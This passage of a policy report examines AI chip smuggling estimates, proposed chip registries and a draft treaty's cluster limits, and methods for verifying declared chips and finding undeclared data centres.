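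The estimate based on sellers gave a median of 700,000. This agrees with the other method, but some of the same reported deals appear in both sets of evidence, which makes the agreement less convincing. Epoch could not tell how many chips in a Financial Times investigation of Chinese sellers also appeared in the Super Micro indictment. Epoch also took part of its model from CNAS, and a third estimate, by the ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria, started from the CNAS figure for 2024. All three are useful for judging the likely scale, but they are not independent.

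The world total of 20.2 million should already include most smuggled chips, because Epoch estimates sales and NVIDIA sold most of these chips through normal channels before they were diverted. Epoch assumes that they came mostly from server builders and smaller cloud companies in Asia, and not from the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI. If so, most of them are probably in the 3.36 million H100-equivalents listed under other owners. They would make up about a fifth of that category at Epoch's median estimate and nearly half at the top of its range.

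### The Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations

Epoch's estimate from diversions depends heavily on two sets of unproven allegations, which account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on its list, or nearly 90%. A case that ended in a plea deal, involving the company Hao Global, covers only 1,776.

The larger case is a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to Super Micro, an American server manufacturer. Prosecutors allege that the men directed servers worth $2.5 billion to an intermediary company, and that most of the servers then went to China through brokers. The indictment gives a figure for servers reaching China only for April and May 2025, when $510 million worth allegedly arrived. Epoch converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, and its model assumes that between half and all of that value reached China.

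According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the real servers had already gone to China, so the defendants allegedly deceived inspectors with non-working replicas that had manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the local law firm representing the site.

If the allegations are true, the shipment records could have been correct even though the buyer's apparent inventory was false. Inspectors could have checked labels against a list of serial numbers, but matching labels would not have proved that working servers were present. BIS's records would not have proved it either, because they cover shipments and, as Avellar and Grunewald note, the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs.

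A record comparing the intermediary's purchases with its data-centre capacity could have shown a serious mismatch without relying on the labels. Prosecutors allege that the company could not have stored or used all the servers it was buying. By Epoch's figures for power per chip, 80,000 chips of the assumed mix would need about 140 megawatts for computing equipment alone. A mismatch can have a lawful explanation, however, because buyers can also rent space elsewhere or buy servers for lawful resale.

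The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA graphics processors, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. NVIDIA had catalogued Megaspeed equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors at the sites it checked. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

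The difference is about 50,000 processors, or 37% of the reported imports. Epoch treats it as possible diversion and assumes that anywhere from none to all of them reached China. All 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, because Epoch assumes that most were Blackwells.

An authority could not use the two totals alone to establish that the processors had been diverted or to confirm that they were still where they should be. Some could have been in transit or storage when NVIDIA compiled its catalogue, or at sites the catalogue did not cover, and Megaspeed could have sold others lawfully. To reconcile the figures, the authority would need the dates of both counts and records of every transfer and loss between them.

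The Megaspeed figures do not match, which gives investigators a reason to ask questions. But in the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly tried to make the inventory match the shipments, so an investigator comparing serial numbers might have found nothing wrong.

### How much capacity could be hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten use the ownership gap to set a rough limit on the size of a hidden cluster. An unknown owner cannot have chips that no manufacturer made, and it cannot have chips that are in somebody else's possession. Leaving aside scrapped chips, this gives

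capacity with unidentified owners = total made − capacity with identified owners.

For Epoch's figures, that is 20.2 million − 15.7 million, or 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace all but about a million of these, though that figure is a judgement, not a calculation. The limit would apply to all unidentified owners together, so a single hidden cluster could reach it only if one owner had gathered all their chips.

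The limit is also sensitive to errors in the world total. If the true total were 5% higher and the identified owners held no more than Epoch estimates, the gap would grow by about a million, or more than a fifth. Chips outside Epoch's dataset, including gaming processors and manufacturers' unsold stock, could widen the gap further.

A more serious difficulty is that chips with a known owner can be at an unknown site. Epoch assigned 15.7 million H100-equivalents to companies but knew the facilities for only about 3 million. A company on the list could keep 50,000 H100s at an undisclosed location without changing either the total or the size of the gap. The gap is therefore an upper limit only on what unknown owners could have.

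The gap is also not evidence that anyone has hidden chips, since it would shrink considerably if every neocloud published its inventory. The evidence for smuggling comes from court cases, sales offers and investigations, and it would be just as strong if Epoch had a complete list of the official buyers.

Electricity use also limits how many chips can be hidden, but only while they are running. By Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of power use, a cluster of a million H100-equivalents would draw about 1,000 megawatts, which would be very hard to conceal.

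## Proposals for chip registries and treaty limits on holdings, 2023 to 2026

Epoch AI had to infer who owned the world's chips from company accounts because no authority keeps a list. Since 2023, researchers have proposed a chip registry that would record which chips exist, who owns them and where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven included a registry of chip locations. One of the seven, a draft treaty from November 2025, would also limit how many chips anyone could keep outside monitored sites.

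### Registries of chip owners

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper by Yonadav Shavit, proposed a directory of chip owners as part of a system for enforcing rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and ask the developer to show that each copy came from a permitted run. But a developer could show inspectors only some of its chips and train another model on the rest. The directory would list every chip and its owner, so inspectors would know which chips the developer had left out.

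*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (CNAS, 2023), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, proposed that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) register exported AI chips, because the agency had no reliable way of knowing where those chips were supposed to be. Exporters would supply the data under a licence that BIS would normally grant, much as sellers of powerful computers already reported to BIS after shipment. Each entry would link a chip's identifier to its owner, who would have to report reselling, destroying or losing the chip.

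BIS would pick identifiers at random every two weeks and require the owners to produce those chips. An owner whose chips were in another company's data centre would have to arrange this with that company. The registry would not cover chips that had never left the United States.

Such a registry depends on accurate reports of changes. If only the seller reports a sale, it can name a buyer that never received the chips. Requiring the buyer to confirm the sale makes a false report harder, because both parties would have to lie. Scrapping a chip involves no buyer who could confirm it, so an owner could remove a working chip from the registry by reporting it as scrapped.

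### Why existing chips are harder to register

A manufacturer can register a new chip before it leaves the factory, and there are few manufacturers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. They conclude that authorities could track new chips from production to installation, and could halt production if tracking failed.

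Existing chips are spread around the world. Most have serial numbers, but an authority would still have to find the chips itself or rely on their owners to declare them.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that an authority could not ignore existing chips, even if new ones soon outnumber them. They are concerned with the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If the world's stock kept tripling every year, as Epoch estimates it did in 2025, today's chips would make up only a ninth of it after two years. But 20 million H100-equivalents could train the same models whether they were all of the world's stock or a ninth of it. The problem would shrink as old chips failed, but Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip lasts a few years, and a developer could do a lot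 of training in that time.

They also doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, because the United States and China would each suspect the other of holding chips back. Remote monitoring might eventually make it unnecessary to move chips or inspect them in person. Citing a 2024 estimate, they expect it to take two to five years to develop mechanisms secure enough to resist a capable government. They think existing chips could be retrofitted in one or two years, but only if authorities were already tracking them.

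### What the draft treaty counts

Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit. Their draft treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be done safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and would have to approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. No government has adopted the draft. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist, and call their numbers best guesses.

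The rules on holdings apply to a "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips count together if they meet any one of three conditions:

- they are in the same place;
- the connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total;
- they are networked to work on the same task.

Boxed chips in a warehouse count under the treaty because they are in the same place, whereas the 2023 US order does not count them. The treaty's drafters probably meant to include storage, since Article V covers surplus and broken chips and uses the word "stockpiles" for small unmonitored holdings. However, the treaty's commentary describes covered clusters as "interconnected", which could suggest that stored chips are excluded.

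The draft measures capacity by adding up each chip's total processing performance (TPP). One H100 has a TPP of 15,824, and the threshold is equivalent to 16 H100s, or 253,184. Using TPP avoids the US order's ambiguity over number formats. For training runs, the draft counts the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

### Two holdings under the definition

Suppose a university department has two servers in one building, each with eight H100s. Their combined TPP of 253,184 and memory of 1,280 gigabytes (16 × 80) are both exactly at the limit. They are not a covered cluster, because the definition requires *more* than 16 H100-equivalents. However, Article V describes the chips that may stay outside monitored sites as having a capacity of *less* than 16, so the servers fit neither description. This gap matters because two eight-chip servers are a fairly ordinary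 purchase.

If the department also keeps a spare H100 in a cupboard, it has 17, and all of them, including the spare, count as a covered cluster.

The second owner is a design company with 60 A100s, 15 in each of four offices. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and up to 80 gigabytes of memory.

| | TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory, gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 253,184 | 16 | 1,280 |
| One office, 15 A100s | 74,880 | 4.7 | 1,200 |
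| All four offices, 60 A100s | 299,520 | 18.9 | 4,800 |

No single office exceeds either limit, but the four together exceed both. If the company uses all 60 chips for one task, the chips are a covered cluster however slow the connections are. If each office works separately, whether the chips are covered depends on the 25-gigabit condition. If each office has a 10-gigabit line, the four lines add up to 40 gigabits per second, although no office can send data faster than 10. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so they may have meant a single link, but their wording refers to a sum.

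The treaty's definition of a covered cluster does not mention ownership. If three companies each keep eight H100s in the same building, the building contains a covered cluster of 24. The treaty makes each government responsible for every covered cluster in its territory, so a government would not have to decide who possessed a cluster before declaring it. The US plan had left the question of possession open.

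### Why 16

Scher and colleagues chose the threshold partly by calculating how long a cluster of that size would take to reach their training limits. They assumed 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which gives

16 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

At that rate, the cluster would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. An owner of unmonitored chips could therefore complete a training run that needed approval, but a prohibited run would take too long to be practical.

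Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. A lower threshold would affect more people and be harder to enforce, because small clusters are difficult to find. The treaty would let its technical body change the threshold, and Scher and colleagues suggest that it might have to fall to eight.

The threshold might have to fall much further if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite research in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability fell by two-thirds each year. At that rate, work that had taken 16 H100s would take about five after one year and less than one after three years. Governments would then have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it is possible. This is one of their reasons for also proposing to restrict research on training methods.

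### Declarations, transfers and broken chips

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would have to find the covered clusters in its territory and bring them into declared facilities. It would also have to give the Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate inspections, a register listing each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days.

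Large data centres could stay where they were, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues considered starting with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents, then moving to those above 10,000. The first group would have ten days to comply. Phasing compliance would give inspectors time to build capacity, but also give governments more time to hide smaller holdings.

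Governments would have to give 14 days' notice before anyone transferred AI chips within a country or across a border. The technical body would have to approve the transfer, and inspectors could watch it. In an emergency, the owner could move the chips first, and the government would report the move afterwards.

This rule has no minimum quantity, so read literally, it would require a student selling a single accelerator to get international approval. This is probably unintended, because the commentary calls only for governments to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. Article VI requires governments to track new chips until they are installed in declared clusters, but it does not specify how to treat small purchases, such as eight chips for an office.

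Broken, surplus and retired chips would count as working chips until the technical body certified their destruction. Destroying them would require supervision, and salvaging their parts would require permission. These rules would prevent owners from taking working chips off the register by claiming to have scrapped them.

An operator that received 20,000 chips, 300 of which failed, would therefore have to account for all 20,000 and show inspectors the broken ones. The Diffusion Rule would have let it subtract the 300. Article V does not mention lost chips, but since a chip leaves the count only when its destruction is certified, an owner would presumably have to keep declaring a lost chip.

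Chips that are not in a covered cluster could stay outside declared facilities as long as their owners did not pool or network them into a covered cluster, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. Governments also could not split up clusters to avoid declaring them. These conditions are meant to stop owners from escaping the threshold by dividing their holdings, but applying them could require evidence of intent. For example, an inspector might find 15 A100s in each of a design company's four offices, whether the company had those offices long before the treaty or chose the arrangement to stay below the limit.

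The treaty would also let its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, limit how many AI chips the world produces each year, so that a country could not build up a large reserve and then withdraw. Owners could still replace old chips and expand modestly for approved uses.

### Capacity limits in other proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten found limits on computing capacity in only two other proposals, both from 2025: *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Each would require a licence above a set level of capacity and ban clusters above a higher level.

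| Proposal | Limit, FLOP/s | Above the limit | H100s at 16 bits | H100s at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 1.6 × 10^16 at 16 bits | declaration and monitoring | 16 | 16 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 | licence | about 100 | about 50 |
| Aguirre | 10^18 | licence | about 1,000 | about 500 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^19 | ban | about 10,100 | about 5,060 |
| Aguirre | 10^20 | ban | about 101,000 | about 50,600 |

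Aguirre's proposed ban starts at the same computing capacity as the reporting requirement in the 2023 US order. Both his ban and Miotti's would affect existing clusters. The Texas data centre in Epoch's estimates has about 250,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice Aguirre's limit and about 25 times Miotti's.

Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals set the same limits on training runs, requiring a licence above 10^25 FLOP and banning runs above 10^27. Their capacity limits differ, which affects how quickly a developer could reach those totals. At 40% utilisation, a cluster just below Miotti's licensing limit would take about eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP, while one just below Aguirre's would take about 290 days. A developer could realistically complete a 290-day run without a licence for its hardware, so under Aguirre's proposal the authority would have to rely more on other ways of detecting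 unlicensed training.

The same times apply to the bans, because each proposal's upper limits for capacity and training are both 100 times its lower ones. A cluster just below Aguirre's ban could complete a prohibited run in about 290 days, but it would already need a licence, so the authority would at least know it existed.

The treaty's threshold is much lower mainly because its training limits are lower. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, so they set the ban at 10^24 FLOP, below the 3 × 10^24 used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. A government that considered 10^27 FLOP a safe limit would have little reason to search for clusters as small as 17 H100s.

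### Adding a memory limit

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a modelling study, finds that capacity split among holdings below the proposed thresholds could still reach regulated training totals, at added cost. Among other remedies, Rahman proposes limiting memory as well as speed.

A chip's memory affects how large a model it can help train, and some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed. An 80-gigabyte A100, for example, has as much memory as an H100 but less than a third of its speed. Under a limit on speed alone, an owner could hold about three times as much memory in A100s as in H100s without being covered. Rahman would add a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, and cover any cluster that exceeded either limit. The treaty originally counted only speed, but its revised definition also includes memory.

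Rahman estimates that the memory limit would raise the cost of secretly training a 10^25 FLOP model by about half. That would discourage some developers, but probably not a determined government.

The burden on ordinary owners is harder to judge. Rahman considers it minimal because research workstations with four to eight chips, and standard servers with 640 gigabytes of memory, would be well below the limit. This is true of servers with eight H100s but not of the newest equipment. According to the same paper, each accelerator in NVIDIA's GB200 system has 192 gigabytes of memory and about 2.3 times the speed of an H100. Eight of them have 1,536 gigabytes and equal about 18 H100-equivalents, so a single server could exceed both limits.

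The change would affect owners of older chips most. Seventeen A100s are only about as fast as five H100s, but their 1,360 gigabytes of memory would make them a covered cluster. At the prices Rahman uses, they cost about $119,000, compared with $425,000 for seventeen H100s. The limit could therefore cover a university laboratory that had bought cheaper chips. Rahman describes the affected clusters as having at least 4,000 gigabytes, over three times the proposed limit. That description leaves out laboratories with 20 or 30 A100s, which would also be covered, so the estimate of the burden is probably too low.

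The proposals also differ on which types of memory count. Rahman would count only high-bandwidth memory, which excludes the graphics cards typically used to render films. The treaty refers to "accelerator memory" in general, and its definition of an AI chip can include hardware designed for other purposes. A studio with sixty 24-gigabyte graphics cards would have 1,440 gigabytes of memory, and might have to move the cards to a declared facility or might have no duty.

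### Objections to registration

CNAS estimated that a full chip registry and inspection programme would cost the US government about $11 million a year, and a pilot less than $1 million. Inspectors would need to examine about one chip in 2,000 each year. CNAS estimated that about 5% of AI chips in data centres fail annually, so operators already replace about a hundred times as many chips as they would have to remove for inspection. It also suggested exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer.

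The treaty would be much more demanding. At the same failure rate, an operator with 100,000 chips would have about 14 failures a day. Returning a broken chip to the manufacturer would require 14 days' notice and international approval, and about 190 more chips would fail during the notice period. The operator could return broken chips in batches, but it would have to store them securely and keep them on the register in the meantime.

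Both proposals try to protect individuals' privacy by leaving out small holdings. The treaty's register would list chips and their locations, and would not need to name their users or describe the users' work. Monitoring how the chips are used raises a more serious privacy concern, because the technical body's staff could see the data used in monitored training runs, which might include health or banking records. Scher and colleagues propose restrictions and logs to prevent unauthorised disclosure. A registry could exist without this monitoring, so the privacy objection is weaker against registration alone.

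Companies could also object that an inventory would reveal their plans. A competitor could learn a lot from the number and type of a company's chips and how they were connected, and frequent updates would show how quickly the company was expanding. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. They would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, including those important to national security. They add that intelligence agencies probably know where most large data centres are. That is less reassuring for a company, because its detailed inventory would go to a body overseen by both the United States and China.

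The most far-reaching objection is that the treaty would give governments too much control over computing. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse centralised chips and monitored training, but argue that the alternative is worse because a company might build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. They suggest limiting the authorities' powers, making their work transparent and requiring several countries to share control. Their argument is less persuasive to someone who doubts that companies will build superintelligence soon, because that person would be accepting the new government powers for much less benefit.

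They also point out that owners would keep their chips, and suggest that the US government would have to pay compensation if it took private property to centralise chips. But owners would lose many of the usual rights of ownership. They would need approval to move or sell their chips, and could destroy them only under supervision. The technical body could order an owner to switch chips off if it could not verify their use, and the treaty would allow mechanisms for the Executive Council to disable chips remotely.

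## Checking declared chips and finding undeclared ones, 2023 to 2026

A chip registry or a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would give an authority a list of chips. The authority would then have to confirm that the listed chips are where their owners claim, and look for undeclared facilities. It would have serial numbers and an address for checking the listed chips, but it may have to search for undeclared facilities with only a map of the country and a rough estimate of how many chips are unaccounted for.

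According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, outsiders can verify the amount and location of an AI developer's computing power now or in the near future. This is plausible for declared chips but much less certain for undeclared ones, where success depends heavily on how many are in one place.

### Ways to check a declaration

Avellar and Grunewald examine ten ways of enforcing US export controls on chips, all of which they think officials could introduce within about a year. They rate each against three kinds of adversary: a well-funded buyer linked to a government, a company buying through shell companies or intermediaries, and a broker set up to sell chips to forbidden destinations. A method rated "high" is difficult for any of them to evade. A sophisticated adversary could get around a "medium" method, and a moderately well-funded one could defeat a "low"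 method alone. The ratings are based on the authors' judgement, not on tests.

They also rate how much access each method requires. The table gives both ratings for the seven methods most relevant to a declared holding. The last column is inferred from how each method works, except for the entry on location checks, which Avellar and Grunewald say do not work during shipping and warehousing.

| Method | Effectiveness | Access required | Works on stored chips? |
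|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | high | invasive | yes, but harder to show that the chips work |
| Random return request | high | relatively invasive | yes |
| Location check from signal delay | high | not invasive | no |
| Fixed cameras | medium | relatively invasive, for setup only | only if they cover the storage area |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | medium | relatively invasive | yes |
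| Audit of capacity provided to customers | medium | relatively invasive | no |
| Check of export documents | low | not invasive | partly, through warehouse records |

Before an on-site inspection, the company would send its inventory, a plan of the racks and its shipping records. BIS inspectors or BIS-accredited auditors would then check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against the inventory. No accreditation scheme for such auditors exists yet. Because inspections are expensive, Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for risky exports and for cases where another check had found something odd.

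A serial number on a label does not prove that the chip underneath is genuine, as the Super Micro allegations illustrate. Inspectors should therefore test whether equipment works and check the labels for tampering. A stronger but slower test uses a secret key that manufacturers build into each advanced chip. Once switched on, the chip can sign a message with this key, which a replica could not do. To test boxed chips this way, staff would have to unpack a sample and install it in a server.

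An inspection can be useful even without an accurate list. If BIS knows that a company has bought many chips, and the company's only building is too small to hold them, the inspector doesn't need to check serial numbers to have good reason to investigate.

Video is cheaper than an in-person visit. Fixed cameras can watch a site continuously, or an employee can carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives directions. The main danger is that AI can now generate convincing fake video in real time. The auditor can make faking harder with unexpected requests, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Avellar and Grunewald still consider video weaker than a visit.

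### Asking for chips at random

Avellar and Grunewald add practical details to the CNAS proposal for random requests. The owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send the chip by an established courier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country when the request arrived. Staff there would check the chip's identity and send it back.

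How well this works depends on the number of requests and the share of chips that are missing. If a share *m* is missing and the authority picks *n* chips at random from a large holding, then

chance of picking at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − m)^n.

CNAS suggested a rate of one chip in 2,000 each year, so an owner with 10,000 chips would receive about five requests a year. If half the chips were missing, the chance of picking at least one missing chip would be 97%. If 5% were missing, the chance would be only 23%, and the authority would need about 50 requests to raise it to 92%. Random requests are therefore much better at exposing an owner who has sold most of a shipment than one who has sold a few hundred chips from a large data centre.

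Newer evidence also suggests that inspections would burden owners more, relative to routine chip replacements, than CNAS's figures implied. CNAS assumed that 5% of chips fail each year, which would make replacements about a hundred times as common as inspections. But Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, replacements would be about nine times as common as inspections. The burden would still be modest, and BIS could lend owners a spare chip while it examined theirs. However, the study covers one centre and only about five replacements a year, so the rate could be quite different elsewhere.

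The lower rate also weakens the objection that the draft treaty's rules on broken chips would overwhelm operators. An operator with 100,000 chips would have to replace about one chip a day instead of 14.

Random requests suit stored chips particularly well, because the owner can send one without interrupting any work. But the requests require a registry, and nobody will request a chip that was never registered.

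### Measuring location by signal delay

No signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be. A server at a known location, which engineers call a landmark, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs its answer with its secret key and sends it back. The limit is

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a signal's round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away by fibre. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip over fibre between a landmark in Singapore and a chip in Hong Kong would take at least about 26 milliseconds.

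A short delay is good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a long delay is much weaker evidence that it is far away, because signals rarely take the shortest route and equipment along the way adds time. An authority needs many landmarks close to the approved sites, or honest owners will often fail the check.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that location-verification software for AI chips would cost under $1 million to develop, and that running the landmark servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Engineers have built a basic version of the software for the H100, and NVIDIA has confirmed that it is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have some means of verifying their location.

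The "high" rating for this method seems generous. Avellar and Grunewald warn that owners could manipulate delays, and that an adversary who took over a landmark could falsify its measurements. Their definition of "high" includes government-backed buyers, who might manage either. The method also can't locate a chip between export and installation, when much diversion happens. If a chip doesn't respond for three months, its owner may have stored or sold it. Inspectors can still use missing responses to decide where to look, especially if owners have to declare when each chip will start running.

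### Auditing the capacity that customers use

Location checks do not show who is using a chip. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computation each cloud customer has received. The cloud company would add up each customer's jobs, compare the result with the chip-hours it had billed and report the totals twice a year. A company that could not measure utilisation could estimate it from power use or apply a standard assumption.

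These audits are meant to enforce possible limits on what foreign cloud companies may sell to particular customers. According to the paper, US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access as of July 2026. To catch customers who use several providers, the companies would also have to share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

An authority that also had the company's inventory could use the same records to look for missing chips. Suppose a company declares 10,000 chips, which could provide about 43.7 million chip-hours over 182 days. If customers' bills account for 36 million and logs of idle time and maintenance account for 3 million, about 4.7 million are unexplained, equal to nearly 1,100 chips running for the whole period.

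The company might have stored those chips, used them for its own unlogged work or moved them abroad. The records cannot show which, because a chip that does no work for customers generates no bill. To find out, an inspector would have to visit the warehouse or ask for some of the chips.

### Looking for sites that nobody declared

Thorough inspections of declared sites can create false confidence. Avellar and Grunewald cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as an example. Its early safeguards focused on inspecting particular facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency later began combining inspections with a wider range of information about each country.

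Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders could probably find an AI chip facility of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, or larger if the owner is not trying to hide it. They expect detection to become much harder below that size.

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, which the building has to remove. A facility with 10,000 H100s fits in about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A row of tall towers beside a fairly small building is therefore unusual enough to notice in a satellite image.

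At 1,000 H100s, or one megawatt, operators typically use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or the ground that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units, a type found on 43% of US commercial buildings. A more detailed image doesn't help much if the equipment is the same. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures from better angles, but they need permission to fly over the country and still show only the outside of the building.

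Electricity records provide a second clue, because a data centre tends to draw a steady load, while most offices and shops use much less power at night. But factories, cryptocurrency mines and large refrigerated buildings also tend to draw steady loads. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. The investigator also needs the electricity company's cooperation, which a hostile government could forbid.

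Smaller loads are far more numerous. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low because it omits many company-owned and Chinese sites. According to the same research, 10,000 to 30,000 data centres are above 0.1 megawatts. An international body could plausibly examine a thousand sites one by one but would struggle with 30,000. Millions of ordinary commercial customers also use about 0.1 megawatts.

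Other signals are less useful for a search. The heavy traffic between chips during training stays inside the data centre, so little of it reaches the public internet. Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up vibrations from cooling equipment, even underground, but they must be near the site, so they can only confirm a site that is already suspected.

All of these methods work only if the chips are running. A warehouse with 100,000 boxed H100s needs almost no power or cooling, and from above it looks like any other warehouse. To find it, investigators would need sales records, shipping records or someone willing to talk.

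### How firm the 10,000-chip limit is

The evidence for the limit is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

No site in the sample fell between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the results would look the same if the classifier's true limit were four megawatts, or 4,000 H100s. Large cooling towers become economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts, which is an independent reason to expect a change at roughly this scale. A range of 4,000 to 10,000 H100s would describe the evidence better than a single figure.

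A search also has to avoid false alarms, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how often these occur. If a classifier found every large data centre but wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a hundred, a search of a million buildings would produce about 10,000 false leads. Investigators could rule out many of them with electricity records or planning permits if the country cooperated.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on one open analysis, which shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts but does not rule it out below that. Intelligence agencies have better images, and may also have intercepted messages or informants. Their limit could therefore be considerably lower, but there is no public evidence from which to estimate it.

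Deliberate concealment, by contrast, could allow a larger facility to go undetected. An owner might disguise a data centre as another kind of building, or keep it out of a utility's records by generating its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden facility of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. At the top of that range, the owner would have to supply about 100 megawatts of power and remove the resulting heat, which would be difficult to hide. This conclusion is again a judgement, and they describe concealment as under-investigated.

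The 10-megawatt limit is also likely to become less useful over time. Satellites and electricity meters measure heat and power, not computation, so as chips become more efficient, a site below the limit will be able to do more computation.

### Six layers of checks

An authority can combine several methods if no single one is reliable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six "layers" of verification for rules on AI projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Each layer is a set of similar methods that together cover both declared and undeclared chips, so in principle a country could rely on any one layer if the others failed.

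| Layer | For declared chips | For undeclared clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | chips sign records of the work they have done | chips stop working without approval |
| Taps on the network | devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips | random checks follow chips from factory to disposal |
| Power meters and other sensors | analysts compare readings with the declared work | servers in tamper-proof cases stop working without approval |
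| Whistleblower programmes | employees report false declarations | employees report hidden sites |
| Interviews | inspectors look for contradictions | inspectors look for contradictions |
| National intelligence | agencies test declarations against their own information | agencies search for hidden sites |

The three technical layers work better for declared chips than for undeclared ones. A network tap or power meter gives no information about a cluster it isn't attached to, so Baker and colleagues list different methods for undeclared chips. They pair the taps with custody checks and the sensors with locked servers, but note that the pairings could equally be swapped.

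Locks that disable unapproved chips could make a hidden cluster useless even if nobody found it. But someone must first install them, which requires using satellite images, informants and intelligence to find chip factories and perhaps older clusters. Baker and colleagues therefore regard the locks as only partly redundant with the other layers. Custody checks have a similar weakness because they work best for chips that an authority has tracked since manufacture. The search for existing chips would depend mainly on the three layers that involve people.

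Experts disagree about how reliable those layers are. Baker and colleagues argue that large AI projects are hard to keep secret because they involve so many people. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's Gemini paper lists 1,254. Hiding a site can also require outside builders and suppliers, whose employees might talk. But projects may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

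In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from the University of Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues are more doubtful about whistleblowers. They consider whistleblower programmes useful in open settings such as academic research, but not for armed forces or secret government projects, because a government could choose loyal staff, keep the project secret from everyone else, or threaten potential whistleblowers and their families. This seems right for the most serious case, in which a government breaks an agreement it has signed. Whistleblowers would be more useful against a company acting without its government's help.

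The technical layers are not ready either. Baker and colleagues expect that the chip-based and external devices could still be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues think countries cannot yet reliably verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation, but could after about five years of serious effort. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board gave estimates for hardware-based checks between governments that ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

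### When several checks help, and when they fail together

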